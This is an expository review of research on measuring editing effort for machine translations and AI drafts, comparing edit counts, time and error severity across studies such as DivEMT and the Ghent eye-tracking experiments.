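An experiment in *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) shows how much two measures of effort can differ. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on neural machine translations of English TED talks. Each corrected the translations of 100 sentences and only marked the wrong words in another 100.

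Correcting took 0.6 keystrokes and clicks per character, while marking took 0.03. Marking saved 95 percent of the effort measured in physical actions, but only about 80 percent measured in time.

Correcting a sentence took 42 more actions than marking one. It also took 42 more seconds in a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths. Combining these figures with the ratios gives roughly 2 actions in 10 seconds for marking and 44 actions in 52 seconds for correcting. Each action therefore took nearly five seconds in marking and just over one second in correcting. Annotators must have spent most of their marking time reading and deciding, which correcting also requires.

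The comparison has two weaknesses. Everyone corrected before they marked, so practice may have made marking faster. Annotators also had no way to mark a missing word or wrong word order, so marking left out part of the work. For example, they could have added a missing "not" when correcting, but could not have marked its absence.

Annotators also found more fault when correcting translations than when marking errors in them. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, and they left 26 percent of sentences unmarked but only 0.3 percent unedited. The translations came from the same system, and automatic scores showed no drastic difference in quality between the two sets. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the gap partly to edits made out of preference and partly to the limits of marking.

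### Why the measures diverge

Reading is the largest activity that an edit count misses. In Ahsan and colleagues' experiment, translators correcting a machine translation waited an average of about 37 seconds before doing anything to it. They had to read the English and Hindi sentences and compare them. Once they started, their pauses averaged less than 8 seconds. An editor who reads for 37 seconds and finds nothing wrong has done much of the work of one who finds an error, but the edit distance is zero.

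The difficulty of a change also has little to do with its length. Herbig and colleagues point out that a very bad translation of a simple sentence can take many edits but little thought to correct, since the editor knows at once what it should say. In a very good translation, the one remaining error may be hard to spot, so correcting it takes few edits but a lot of thought. An LLM draft is more often like the very good translation, because its errors tend to occur in otherwise fluent text.

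Looking something up takes time but changes nothing in the draft. Ahsan and colleagues let their translators use the web and dictionaries, so the editing times include lookups, which HTER does not count. When Kreutzer and colleagues let annotators choose between marking and correcting, the most common policy was to mark wrong words, partly because annotators then didn't have to look up a replacement.

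Editors also type in different ways. In a study by Ahsan and colleagues, one translator correcting machine translations used 63 percent of keystrokes for deleting, while another used 11 percent. The share used to move around the text ranged from 8 to 52 percent. One person may delete a whole phrase and retype it, while another moves the cursor to the wrong letter and changes only that. Both methods can produce the same text, so these habits affect keystroke counts but not HTER.

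Kreutzer and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in effort came from the annotators, the talks and the length of the sentences. Differences between annotators were the largest source of variation in actions per character but the smallest in time, after sentence length and the talk. Part of this contrast arises because they divided the number of actions by length but did not do the same for time. Still, at least in this experiment, annotators accounted for more of the variation in actions than talks did, and less of the variation in time.

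Logging software adds its own error. The editing program that Scarton and colleagues used recorded keys but not the mouse, so a translator who cut and dragged text with the mouse would appear to have done less work than they had. The researchers suggest this is why keystrokes had no clear advantage over HTER for one of their five translators. The explanation is uncertain, because that translator pressed more keys per character than the other four.

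### Languages, systems and translators

In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professional translators work on the same English texts, with three translators for each of six target languages. They translated some documents from scratch and corrected machine translations of others, produced by Google Translate or the open model mBART-50. The speeds below are medians, in English words per minute, and the gain is the median increase in speed over translating from scratch.

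| Target language | From scratch | Correcting Google Translate | Gain | Amount of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 119% | Low |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 96% | Low |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 84% | Low |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 71% | Highest |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 34% | Low |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 32% | Second highest |

Across most of these languages, translators saved more time where they edited less. The Dutch and Italian translators changed little, saved a lot of time and left about a quarter of Google's sentences unedited. The Vietnamese translators changed a lot, saved little time and left only about 3 percent unedited.

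The Turkish and Ukrainian results don't fit this pattern. The Ukrainian translators edited Google's output most heavily, but their gain in speed was about twice that of the Turkish translators, who edited it lightly. The Turkish translators were already fast without help, so they had less to gain. With three people per language, the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the languages or the individuals. The same HTER can therefore correspond to a large time saving for one group and a small one for another.

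The measures agreed much better when comparing the two translation systems. In all six languages, translators made fewer changes to Google Translate's output than to mBART-50's and also worked faster with it. Each document went through every condition, and the translators did not know that there were two systems, so neither the choice of texts nor a preference for one system explains the result. But the two systems' automatic quality scores were far apart, so the experiment does not show that edits and time would agree for systems of similar quality.

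Comparisons between translators are less consistent. In Scarton and colleagues' experiment, the translator who pressed the fewest keys per character was also the slowest. The fastest took 2.4 seconds per word and pressed about as many keys per character as the slowest. All five translators corrected the same segments, so these differences came entirely from the translators. An organization would have ranked them differently by edit count than by time.

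In Ahsan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, translators who accepted more of the machine translations also sped up more. The four who left between 18 and 25 percent of them unchanged worked at least three times as fast as they did from scratch. The one who changed every segment was 7 percent slower than from scratch. The experiments' results probably differ because Ahsan and colleagues compared each translator with their own normal speed, which removes the effect of being a fast or slow worker. But accepting a translation is also quicker than correcting it, whether or not the translation is right. Five evaluators found no significant difference in quality between the corrected translations and those made from scratch, though they checked only 47 pairs and did not compare the translators who accepted the most with the rest.

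Translators' impressions of the work can differ from both measures. At the end of the DivEMT experiment, Sarti and colleagues asked the 18 translators to rate how fast each way of working had felt, from 1 to 7. Four felt correcting had been slower than translating from scratch, although all had in fact been faster. Translators who noticed more problematic mistranslations tended to feel they had gained less (a correlation of −0.60). Sarti and colleagues suspect that a few very bad translations influenced these impressions more than the average ones did. If so, the effort people remember may follow severe errors more closely than the number of words they changed, but a questionnaire at the end of the task can't show which errors they had in mind.

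## Translation experiments relating effort to the type and severity of errors

Measures of effort can all rise with the severity of errors even when they give different results. Translation researchers test whether worse errors take more work to correct by classifying the errors in a machine translation and comparing the classes with the edits, time and eye movements of the people who correct it. Some researchers rank errors by how hard they are to correct, and others by how much they damage the text. These rankings can differ, since a missing "not" is easy to correct but very damaging.

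### Errors ranked by difficulty

Temnikova (2010), in *Cognitive Evaluation Approach for a Controlled Language Post-Editing Experiment*, ranked ten kinds of error from easiest to hardest to correct.

| Rank | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | Right word in the wrong form |
| 2 | Synonym in the wrong style |
| 3 | Wrong word |
| 4 | Extra word |
| 5 | Missing word |
| 6 | Mistranslated idiom |
| 7 | Wrong punctuation mark |
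| 8 | Missing punctuation mark |
| 9 | Single word in the wrong place |
| 10 | Whole phrase in the wrong place |

Temnikova ranked errors by how hard they are to correct, basing the order on theories of reading and working memory without timing any editors. An editor can fix a wrong word ending by recalling a grammar rule, but has to understand the whole sentence to see where a misplaced phrase belongs.

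The test of the ranking used data from an earlier experiment in which 25 translation specialists corrected machine translations of two sets of emergency instructions, each about 140 words long. The instructions for a nuclear attack were in ordinary English, while those for a chemical attack were in a simplified English with short sentences and no idioms. On average across seven target languages, the simplified text took 20 percent less time to correct and needed 18 percent fewer changes. In Dutch and Maltese, it took less time but needed slightly more changes.

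Evaluators then counted the errors of each kind in the Bulgarian, Russian and Spanish versions. The most common errors in the simplified text were wrong word forms, ranked easiest to correct, and it had no errors of punctuation or word order, ranked hardest. These counts agree with the ranking but barely test it, because nobody measured how long each kind of error took to correct. *Applying the Cognitive Machine Translation Evaluation Approach to Arabic*, by Temnikova, Zaghouani and colleagues, found a similar pattern in three news articles, again by counting errors. The translation that needed the most correction had many misplaced words, while the most common errors in the one that needed the least were wrong word forms.

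Koponen, Aziz and colleagues found that wrong word forms and synonyms were associated with short editing times, and idioms and word order with long ones, according to the summary by Zaretskaya, Vela and colleagues (2016) in *Measuring Post-editing Time and Effort for Different Types of Machine Translation Errors*. Keystrokes showed no such relationship. The number of keystrokes depended more on who was typing than on the kind of error, according to Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*.

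Even a perfect ranking of errors by how hard they are to correct would not rank them by severity. Temnikova ranks a missing comma as harder to correct than a missing word, and puts all missing words in one category, although leaving out "not" usually changes the meaning of a sentence more than leaving out "very".

### One error at a time

Most machine-translated sentences in these experiments had several errors, which makes it hard to tell which of them took up the editor's time. Zaretskaya and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 200 short sentences, translated from English into German, in which professional annotators had found exactly one error and classified it using MQM categories. Nineteen translation students made the corrections, and most sentences were corrected by four or five of them. Braces marked the faulty words, and the students were told to change nothing else.

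The average correction took 41 seconds and changed 24 percent of the words. The table shows the ten most frequent types of error.

| Error type | Sentences | Average time | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly literal translation | 18 | 58 seconds | 43% |
| Names of companies, books and so on | 6 | 56 seconds | 30% |
| Other mistranslation | 41 | 47 seconds | 26% |
| Spelling | 9 | 40 seconds | 16% |
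| Function words, such as articles | 30 | 37 seconds | 18% |
| Word order | 9 | 37 seconds | 16% |
| Local conventions | 14 | 35 seconds | 22% |
| Omission | 12 | 33 seconds | 17% |
| Word form | 34 | 33 seconds | 18% |
| Typography and punctuation | 7 | 27 seconds | 36% |

Overly literal translations took the most time and the most editing. Typographical errors, such as a missing quotation mark, took the least time but the second most editing. Zaretskaya and colleagues found that some students inserted the missing mark, while others deleted the neighbouring word and retyped it. Across all corrections, time and the amount of editing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

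A missing "not" would count as an omission or a missing function word. Both kinds of error took less time and editing than average to correct. Fixing the only wrong number in the set took 26 seconds and changed 12 percent of the words, but one sentence is weak evidence.

Zaretskaya and colleagues did not rate severity, so a category such as mistranslation may include both trivial and serious errors. Braces also marked the errors, so the students did not have to search for them, and an error that is hard to find can be easy to fix once it is marked. That may be why word order, the hardest kind of error in Temnikova's ranking, took slightly less time than average here, and why punctuation was so quick.

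Even with the error marked, the students worked very differently. Their agreement was 0.36 for the amount of editing and 0.16 for time, where 1 is complete agreement. All the students who corrected a given sentence produced the same wording in only 17 percent of cases. Errors of spelling and function words had few solutions, while overly literal translations had many. Correcting a literal translation may therefore take effort partly because the student has to choose between acceptable alternatives, and that effort is unrelated to how harmful the original was.

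### Errors weighted by severity

Daems and her co-authors at Ghent University came closest to testing severity itself. They published an analysis of ten master's students in 2015 and added 13 professional translators in 2017. The texts were eight newspaper passages, 63 sentences in all, which Google Translate had translated into Dutch in 2014, before it used neural networks.

Two of the researchers first read only the Dutch translations and marked everything wrong with them, such as faulty grammar, spelling mistakes and sentences that made no sense. They called these acceptability errors. Then they compared the translations with the English and marked every difference in meaning as an adequacy error. They kept only the errors they agreed on, which left 201 acceptability errors and 86 adequacy errors.

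Each type of error had a weight from 0 to 4, reflecting how much it interferes with understanding the text. A capitalization error had a weight of 1, a structural problem 3 and a contradiction 4. These weights are closer to a measure of severity than Temnikova's ranking is, but they don't measure harm, since a fluent sentence that recommends the wrong dose is easy to understand and could still harm a patient.

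The participants corrected the translations to a publishable standard, with no time limit, while software logged their typing and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. For each sentence, the researchers divided the total weight of its errors by its number of words. They then tested whether this figure predicted the effort spent on the sentence, allowing for differences between participants and between sentences.

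Effort rose with error severity on most measures in the 2017 analysis, which covered 721 corrected sentences. Sentences with a higher error weight had a higher HTER, took more time, and involved more fixations and more separate bursts of typing. Daems and colleagues estimated that each point of error weight added about 3.5 seconds to the time spent on a sentence. In a sentence of average length (18 words), each point also added about 1.7 percentage points to HTER, so a contradiction added about 7 points.

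These results don't separate the number of errors from their severity. Four capitalization errors have the same total weight as one contradiction, and Daems and colleagues did not check whether an unweighted error count would have predicted effort just as well.

In the 2015 paper *The Impact of Machine Translation Error Types on Post-Editing Effort Indicators*, Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues tested the weight of acceptability errors and the weight of adequacy errors as separate predictors of effort. The acceptability weight predicted all six of their effort measures, and adding the adequacy weight did not significantly improve any of the predictions.

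The students' effort tracked the errors that were visible in the Dutch text alone. Many of these were also errors of meaning. If a wrong word made a sentence illogical, the annotators marked it in both categories. The adequacy weight could mainly add errors that changed the meaning but left the Dutch plausible, as a missing "not" often does. The students may have overlooked some of these errors or fixed them quickly.

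Daems and colleagues found the result counterintuitive because Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie had found errors in transferring meaning more demanding than mechanical ones. But the two studies' categories don't match exactly. Lacruz and colleagues defined a mechanical error as one an editor can fix without the source text, whereas an acceptability error is one a reader can notice without it. The Ghent data also had fewer than half as many adequacy errors as acceptability errors, which made an effect harder to detect.

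### Different measures respond to different errors

Daems and colleagues also tested which types of error predicted each measure of effort. The table lists the error types that their statistical procedure kept in the 2017 analysis. "Meaning shifts" excludes words translated in the wrong sense, which had their own category.

| Measure of effort | Types of error kept as predictors |
|---|---|
| HTER | Agreement, meaning shifts, spelling |
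| Bursts of typing per word | Meaning shifts, grammar, structure, word order |
| Time per word | Coherence |
| Fixations per word | Coherence, meaning shifts |
| Average length of a fixation | Meaning shifts |
| Share of time in pauses | Grammar |
| Average pause ratio | Coherence, structure |

Coherence errors are mostly logical problems, such as a sentence that contradicts the one before, and they were the only type to predict editing time. For the professionals, each point of coherence weight added almost 10 seconds, nearly three times the figure for errors in general. But coherence errors did not predict HTER, perhaps because an editor can have to reread a whole paragraph to work out what it should say and then change only a couple of words.

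The opposite happened with spelling errors and agreement errors, such as a plural verb after a singular noun. They predicted only HTER, and spelling errors did so mainly for the students. If a company used HTER to decide what to improve in its translation system, it might work on agreement and spelling while contradictions took up most of its translators' time.

HTER did reflect some serious errors. Meaning shifts predicted both HTER and how often editors looked at the text. But in an 18-word sentence, each point of severity weight added about 2.2 percentage points to HTER for meaning shifts and 3.9 for agreement errors. The two figures would be the same if HTER followed severity. Their margins of error, about 0.9 and 1.5 points, are too wide to establish that they differ.

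The individual pairings in the table are not very secure. When Daems and colleagues tested the types one at a time, none of the four predictors of typing bursts and neither predictor of the average pause ratio was clearly significant. The 2015 analysis, which used the same texts and students, found that both structural and coherence errors predicted time. All the corrections also come from the same 63 sentences, so a few unusual sentences could strongly influence the results. The broader finding is more secure because several measures support it. It is that a measure based on the final text and measures of the editing process respond to partly different errors.

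Word order did not predict time here either, although Koponen's team had found that it did. Daems and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of coherence errors, which earlier classifications left out.

*Time Is Effort* uses a much larger dataset, from grammar correction. Eight professional editors corrected three versions of 5,789 English sentences: the original and the outputs of two grammar tools. Removing very slow corrections and merging duplicates left 14,112 timed corrections. The researchers used the number and type of edits in each correction to predict how long it had taken.

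Paraphrasing and rewriting had by far the largest effect on time, even though the editors had instructions to make minimal edits and avoid rewriting. The figures below are the extra seconds for an increase of one standard deviation in each type of edit.

| Type of edit | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or rewriting | 10.2 seconds |
| Punctuation | 4.6 seconds |
| Prepositions | 4.0 seconds |
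| Verbs | 3.4 seconds |
| Nouns | 3.2 seconds |
| Spelling | 1.9 seconds |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.2 seconds |

The figures partly reflect how common each type of edit is, since the count of a rare type varies little from sentence to sentence and so can't explain much of the variation in time spent. This may be why punctuation ranks so high. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting also took time.

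The predictions were only moderately accurate. Their best correlation with the actual times was 0.565, so the edits and the length of the sentence accounted for about a third of the variation. Predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, for corrections that took about 30 seconds. Distinguishing 24 types of edit hardly helped, since a model that used only whether each edit inserted, deleted or replaced something had a correlation of 0.559.

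Grammatical types are a poor guide to severity, and the dataset has no severity ratings.

### Better systems, fewer edits and unpredictable times

The statistical translation systems in the Ghent experiments made many visible errors, and their average HTER was above 50 percent. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) studied more fluent output in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*. They had 13 neural systems translate eight documents, totaling 99 lines, from English into Czech. Eleven of the systems were their own, mostly the same model at different stages of training, and the others came from Google and Microsoft. For comparison, they added an existing human translation and the untranslated English text, which editors had to translate from scratch.

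Fifteen professional translators corrected these versions without knowing which system had produced each one. Zouhar and colleagues measured each system's quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation. They measured editing by how similar the corrected version was to the draft, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Output from systems with higher BLEU scores needed less editing. The similarity between the output and its corrected version rose by about 0.01 with each additional BLEU point. But BLEU had no clear relationship with editing time. The system with the lowest score, 25, had the most heavily edited output, with a similarity of 0.65, and correcting it took 5.1 seconds per word. The researchers' document-level system, which used the surrounding text when translating, scored 37 and tied for the highest similarity, 0.80. Correcting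 its output took 8.0 seconds per word, longer than the 6.0 seconds for translating from scratch.

Before making their first change, the translators also spent longer on the document-level system's output (1.6 seconds per word) than on the weakest system's (1.0). This may be because fluent text hides its errors, a possibility Zouhar and colleagues mention, but it may also be chance. Only one translator worked on each system's version of a document, so a slow translator could raise the time recorded for a good system. The timings also included distractions, and the researchers had to cap thinking time at ten seconds per word.

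Seventeen reviewers then checked the results. They were told to correct only true errors and to rate each one's severity from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). Because the review came after the first round of editing, most of the ratings are for errors that the translators had missed or introduced, so they don't measure how severe the errors in the original drafts were. Average severity had no significant relationship with a system's BLEU score.

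Some of the unedited text went straight to the reviewers, though, so we can compare how much they changed a text with how severe they considered its errors.

| Text given to the reviewers | Similarity before and after review | Review time per word | Severity per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human translation, unedited | 0.87 | 5.3 seconds | 0.59 |
| New human translation from scratch | 0.88 | 3.4 seconds | 0.61 |
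| Document-level system, unedited | 0.92 | 4.0 seconds | 0.83 |
| Document-level system, after editing | 0.95 | 2.3 seconds | 0.28 |

The edited machine translation needed the fewest changes and had the least severe errors. The reviewers changed the unedited machine translation less than either human translation but rated its errors as considerably more severe, so it ranks second by amount of editing and last by severity. The comparison involves one system and 99 lines, and different reviewers worked on different documents. Still, it is one of the few in which the same people both edited the texts and rated the severity of the errors.

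### Single texts and whole systems

Other studies compare edits with ratings of overall quality, which are easier to collect than severity ratings. Snover et al. and Bentivogli et al. found correlations that imply quality ratings account for between a third and two-fifths of the variation in editing.

Snover's result came from a small sample in one language pair. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016) re-examined HTER on a larger scale, in nine language pairs. It compared HTER with HBLEU, which also measures a draft against its corrected version but counts shared word sequences instead of edits. HBLEU correlated significantly better with human judgment in two of the pairs, and the two measures did equally well in the other seven.

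Quality estimation systems predict how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with, and developers often test them by how well they predict HTER. *Is all that Glitters* also found that the systems ranked differently when tested against direct assessments, in which people score how well a translation conveys the meaning of the original. It therefore recommends direct assessment for future tests.

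Later datasets contain both kinds of label. *MLQE-PE* (2020) has direct assessments and corrected translations for seven language pairs, and organizers of quality estimation competitions used it in 2020 and 2021. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), which focuses on Indian languages, combines 73,829 corrected translations with direct assessments and some MQM scores. Where a sentence has both a correction and an MQM score, researchers can compare HTER with weighted errors as well as with overall quality.

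Researchers can correlate edits with ratings at the sentence level, by comparing the edits and ratings of each sentence, or at the system level, by averaging both over all of a system's output and comparing the averages. The two correlations can be very different, as in this invented example, where three systems each write three texts.

| System | Edits in each text | Average edits | MQM penalty of each text | Average penalty |
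|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 5, 1, 0 | 2 |
| B | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 10, 1, 1 | 4 |
| C | 7, 9, 11 | 9 | 15, 2, 1 | 6 |

The correlation between average edits and average penalty is 1 across the systems, but the correlation between edits and penalty is −0.15 across the nine texts. Within each system, the text with the fewest edits has the largest penalty. Someone using edit counts would rightly choose system A, but would identify the text with 11 edits and a penalty of 1 as the most harmful and miss the one with 7 edits and a penalty of 15.

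A good system-level correlation is therefore no evidence that a measure works for single texts, and even the system-level agreement may not carry over to other systems. *Time Is Effort* ranked grammar tools by predicted editing time and compared the results with human rankings. A strong negative correlation would mean that people preferred the tools whose output needed the least work. The correlation for six tools was −0.94 on one set of texts and −0.63 on another. But for 15 newer tools it was +0.63, so people tended to prefer the tools whose output was predicted to need the most work.

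That group included corrections by GPT-3.5 and by human editors. They ranked well above the others and contained two to three times as many edits, because they rewrote sentences that the other tools only repaired. Without three outliers, the correlation fell to −0.27. The model estimated editing time by comparing each tool's output with independently written corrections, so it counted every difference in wording as remaining work.

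## Serious errors that editors leave in place

An edit count includes only what an editor changed, so researchers have to check the finished text to learn what the editor missed. Some plant errors in a draft and see which ones remain after editing. Others ask annotators to mark the errors before and after editing, or ask experts to rate the edited versions. Such checks can also show how often editors change wording that was already correct.

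### Planted errors in translations

Sarti and colleagues planted the same 13 critical errors in Italian and Dutch machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts. One English abstract reads "No significant differences were found", and the researchers removed the negation from the translation. Elsewhere they replaced the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with protein kinase. They also swapped numbers, altered acronyms and translated the title *The Last of Us* word for word.

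Twenty-four professional translators corrected the drafts, with the English beside the translation. Six of them, three per language, worked on text without highlights. The other 18 were split into three groups of six and saw possible errors highlighted. For one group, the highlights marked passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. For another, they marked words where the translation model's uncertainty was high, and for the third, words that a separate evaluation model classified as errors.

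The table shows the share of translators who changed each planted error. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares among the three groups with highlights.

| Planted error | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 100% | 50–100% |
| Title translated word for word | 83% | 100% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67% | 67–83% |
| Wrong term | 67% | 50–83% |
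| Negation removed | 50% | 33–50% |
| Wrong name | 50% | 67–83% |
| Name translated word for word | 50% | 50–83% |
| Numbers swapped | 17% | 33–67% |
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 0%, 0%, 0% and 17% | 17–58% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

Without highlights, all six translators changed the added text and five changed the title. Three put back the negation. Only one corrected the swapped numbers, and three of the four wrong acronyms went uncorrected. The translators could have found any of these errors by comparing the translation with the English, but a wrong acronym or number looks as normal in a sentence as the right one.

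Sarti and colleagues called all 13 errors critical, though some could do much more harm than others. The missing negation in the medical abstract would give readers the wrong result, while the error in the post's title would only seem odd. Yet in the published examples, restoring the title takes four edits and restoring the negation takes one. The expected-cost model multiplies the size of a repair by the chance that someone makes it, so the title adds about 3.3 edits per translator and the negation 0.5.

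Highlights raised the share of planted errors that translators changed, but they did not help with the removed negation. In two of the groups, all 12 translators saw a highlight for that error, but only five corrected it. A highlight can mark the words around a gap but not the missing word. The translators may have checked the highlighted words, found nothing wrong and moved on.

Highlights may also have made people more careful in general. One segment contained two wrong acronyms. The first was not highlighted for the group whose highlights came from earlier translators, but more than half of that group changed it, compared with none of the six people who worked on plain text. The Dutch translators in the group saw a highlight on the second acronym, which could explain part of the difference. Chance could also explain part of it, because each group consisted of different people.

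Most translators who saw highlights said afterwards that these had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest otherwise, so editors' own accounts are not a reliable check on what they overlooked.

Every translator received the same drafts, but highlights more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch. If the amount of editing measured draft quality, the highlights would seem to have made the Italian drafts much worse and the Dutch drafts better.

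### Errors that remained after editing

Sarti and colleagues also had other translators review 148 randomly chosen segments, in the original draft and in every edited version, and mark each error as minor or major. The table combines their counts with the share of text each group edited in the whole experiment. The penalty uses the default MQM weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

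| Version | Text edited | Major errors | Minor errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italian draft** | – | 55 | 95 | 370 |
| Edited without highlights | 5% | 19 | 79 | 174 |
| Highlights from earlier translators | 12% | 6 | 38 | 68 |
| Highlights from the translation model | 13% | 42 | 77 | 287 |
| Highlights from the evaluation model | 16% | 28 | 71 | 211 |
| **Dutch draft** | – | 39 | 95 | 290 |
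| Edited without highlights | 14% | 24 | 77 | 197 |
| Highlights from earlier translators | 10% | 32 | 88 | 248 |
| Highlights from the translation model | 11% | 18 | 66 | 156 |
| Highlights from the evaluation model | 9% | 30 | 104 | 254 |

One result supports the idea that editing follows severity. Without highlights, editing reduced major errors by 65 percent in Italian and 38 percent in Dutch, but minor errors by only 17 and 19 percent. The percentage reduction was therefore about four times as large for major errors as for minor ones in Italian, and twice as large in Dutch. If every repair took the same number of edits, this ratio would have to be five to one for edits to match the MQM weights. The true ratios may be lower, because these are net figures and editors also introduced new errors, most of them probably minor.

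But the groups that edited more did not reliably remove more of the penalty. The Italian translators without highlights edited 5 percent of the text and removed 196 points, while those who followed the evaluation model's highlights edited three times as much and removed 159. The Dutch translators without highlights edited 14 percent and removed 93. Good highlights mattered more than the amount of editing, at least in Italian, where the group whose highlights were based on earlier translators' changes edited 12 percent and removed 302 points.

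The Dutch results fit the claim somewhat better, since the two groups that edited least also removed the smallest penalties. Each group had three translators, and the annotators may not have been equally strict, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The kind of text also affected how much people edited. Accuracy errors were more common in the medical abstracts and style errors in the social media posts. Without highlights, the Italian translators edited 2 percent of the medical text and 9 percent of the posts, and the Dutch translators edited 10 and 19 percent. The posts were full of slang and abbreviations, so their translations may have been worse. Still, a developer relying on edit counts would focus on the posts, although a mistake in a medical abstract could do more harm.

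Fast translators edited much less than slow ones. Among the Dutch translators, the fastest third changed 3 percent of the medical text and 6 percent of the posts, while the others changed 11 to 12 percent and 17 to 18 percent. Yet Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the text improved. If the fast translators improved the text as much as the others did, much of the extra editing must have been rewording. But a sample of 24 translators is too small to rule out a modest difference in quality.

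### Subject knowledge

An editor who doesn't know the subject may leave an error alone because it looks like a correct technical term. When Minder and colleagues had translators and specialists in language technology correct abstracts from that field, the translators' average HTER was more than ten points lower than the specialists'. The researchers suggest this may be because translators know the guidelines against unnecessary changes, or because they lack the knowledge to recognize the errors.

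The annotated texts support both explanations. The translators left 131 errors untouched, about 37 percent of those in the drafts, and the specialists left 68, about 19 percent. The specialists also did more unnecessary rewording, and they introduced 33 errors into text that had been correct, compared with 26 for the translators. Even so, the specialists' finished texts were better. On a scale where 100 is a perfect translation, the drafts averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the specialists' versions 87.2.

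A developer who had only the translators' edits would have thought the drafts better than they were. Terminology errors remained after editing, even though the editors often rated such errors in questionnaires as more severe than errors of grammar or punctuation. The drafts had between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. The translators' versions still had 2.6, and the specialists' had 1.6. Replacing a wrong term takes only a few keystrokes, but the editor has to know the right one.

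These comparisons have some weaknesses. The HTER averages cover all 337 edited texts, while the missed errors come from annotations of only the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected. There were 16 specialists but only four translators, so one careless translator could have a large effect. All the critical errors that remained after editing were in one translator's version of one text. That also reflects well on editing, because the other editors' versions had none.

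HTER works better in this experiment for comparing translation systems, since it ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators' quality scores for the drafts. But its averages over the two groups of editors were almost evenly spaced, at 10.5 percent for DeepL, 14.1 for Systran and 17.5 for eTranslation. The annotators found a particularly large gap between Systran and eTranslation. A larger share of eTranslation's errors were major or critical, and it was the only system that produced hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the original.

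Editing also changed how the systems ranked. DeepL's drafts were the best, but Systran's scored higher after editing, with an average of 89.7 compared with 84.5 for DeepL's. The types of error may explain this. About a quarter of DeepL's errors were in conveying meaning, compared with about a tenth of Systran's, whose errors were mostly in language and terminology. An editor can notice awkward language without checking the original, but has to compare the two texts to find a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

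A bad draft can also receive a lot of editing and still end up worse than the others. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had professional translators correct the output of several English–Spanish systems. The system with the lowest automatic quality score needed the most editing, measured by either HTER or the operations the translators actually performed, and its translations were still the worst after editing. The amount of editing was therefore a good indicator of which system was weakest, but it didn't show that the translators had fixed every error.

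### Changes to text that was already correct

Editors can leave serious errors in a text while spending much of their effort on unnecessary changes. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) judged every edit that five translation students made to a Finnish machine translation of a short BBC text. They counted an edit as necessary only if the sentence would otherwise have been ungrammatical, hard to understand or wrong in meaning, and found that 34 percent of the edits were unnecessary. The students had been told to keep as much of the machine translation as possible and to change the sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear.

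Many of the unnecessary edits changed the word order, which is fairly free in Finnish, or deleted personal pronouns. The standard for a necessary edit was strict. For example, if the machine had translated the same English word in two acceptable ways, making the translations consistent counted as unnecessary, although many readers would see it as an improvement. The sample was only five students and 385 words of English.

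Koponen and Salmi cite larger shares of missed errors from a 2013 study by de Almeida. Preferential edits accounted for 16 to 25 percent of cases in that study, depending on the language pair. Editors failed to make an essential change in 11 to 15 percent of cases and introduced a new error in about 5 percent. Because preferential edits raise the edit count and missed errors lower it, an editor who fixed every error could have the same count as one who missed several and made preferential edits elsewhere.

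Averaging over many editors solves this problem only if editors make about as many unnecessary changes to one system's output as to another's. *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) found that they do not. The study extended the Finnish experiment to 33 students and compared neural, statistical and rule-based translation systems, the last of which rely on grammar rules written by people. The students made an especially large number of unnecessary edits to the rule-based output, yet it was more likely than the others to be right about certain verb forms and ambiguous words.

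An edit count would therefore have penalized the rule-based system for clumsy wording as well as for errors. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin argue that researchers who use edits to compare systems should allow for both over-editing and under-editing. They recommend having several people edit each text and checking the edits themselves. Companies that collect edits from a writing assistant's users can rarely do either, because normally only one person edits each draft.

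Clinicians make similar edits to AI drafts of medical notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians who turned paragraphs into bullet lists, moved a patient's surgical history to another section and cut repetitive text. They also corrected names, doses and details of tests.

### Editors with nothing to compare

The translators in most of these experiments could check each sentence against the original. Someone who edits an AI draft often has no original, and must rely on memory, other records or whether the draft makes sense. In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi had 48 people correct a machine translation without seeing the English original.

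The participants could often use context to correct wrong word forms and muddled relations between words, but they had more trouble recovering the meaning when idioms were mistranslated or content was missing. They got the meaning right in about half of the sentences they edited. An edit count would have included their changes to the other half without showing that the meaning was still wrong.

Physicians also missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply. Four of the replies contained a planted factual error or a potentially harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

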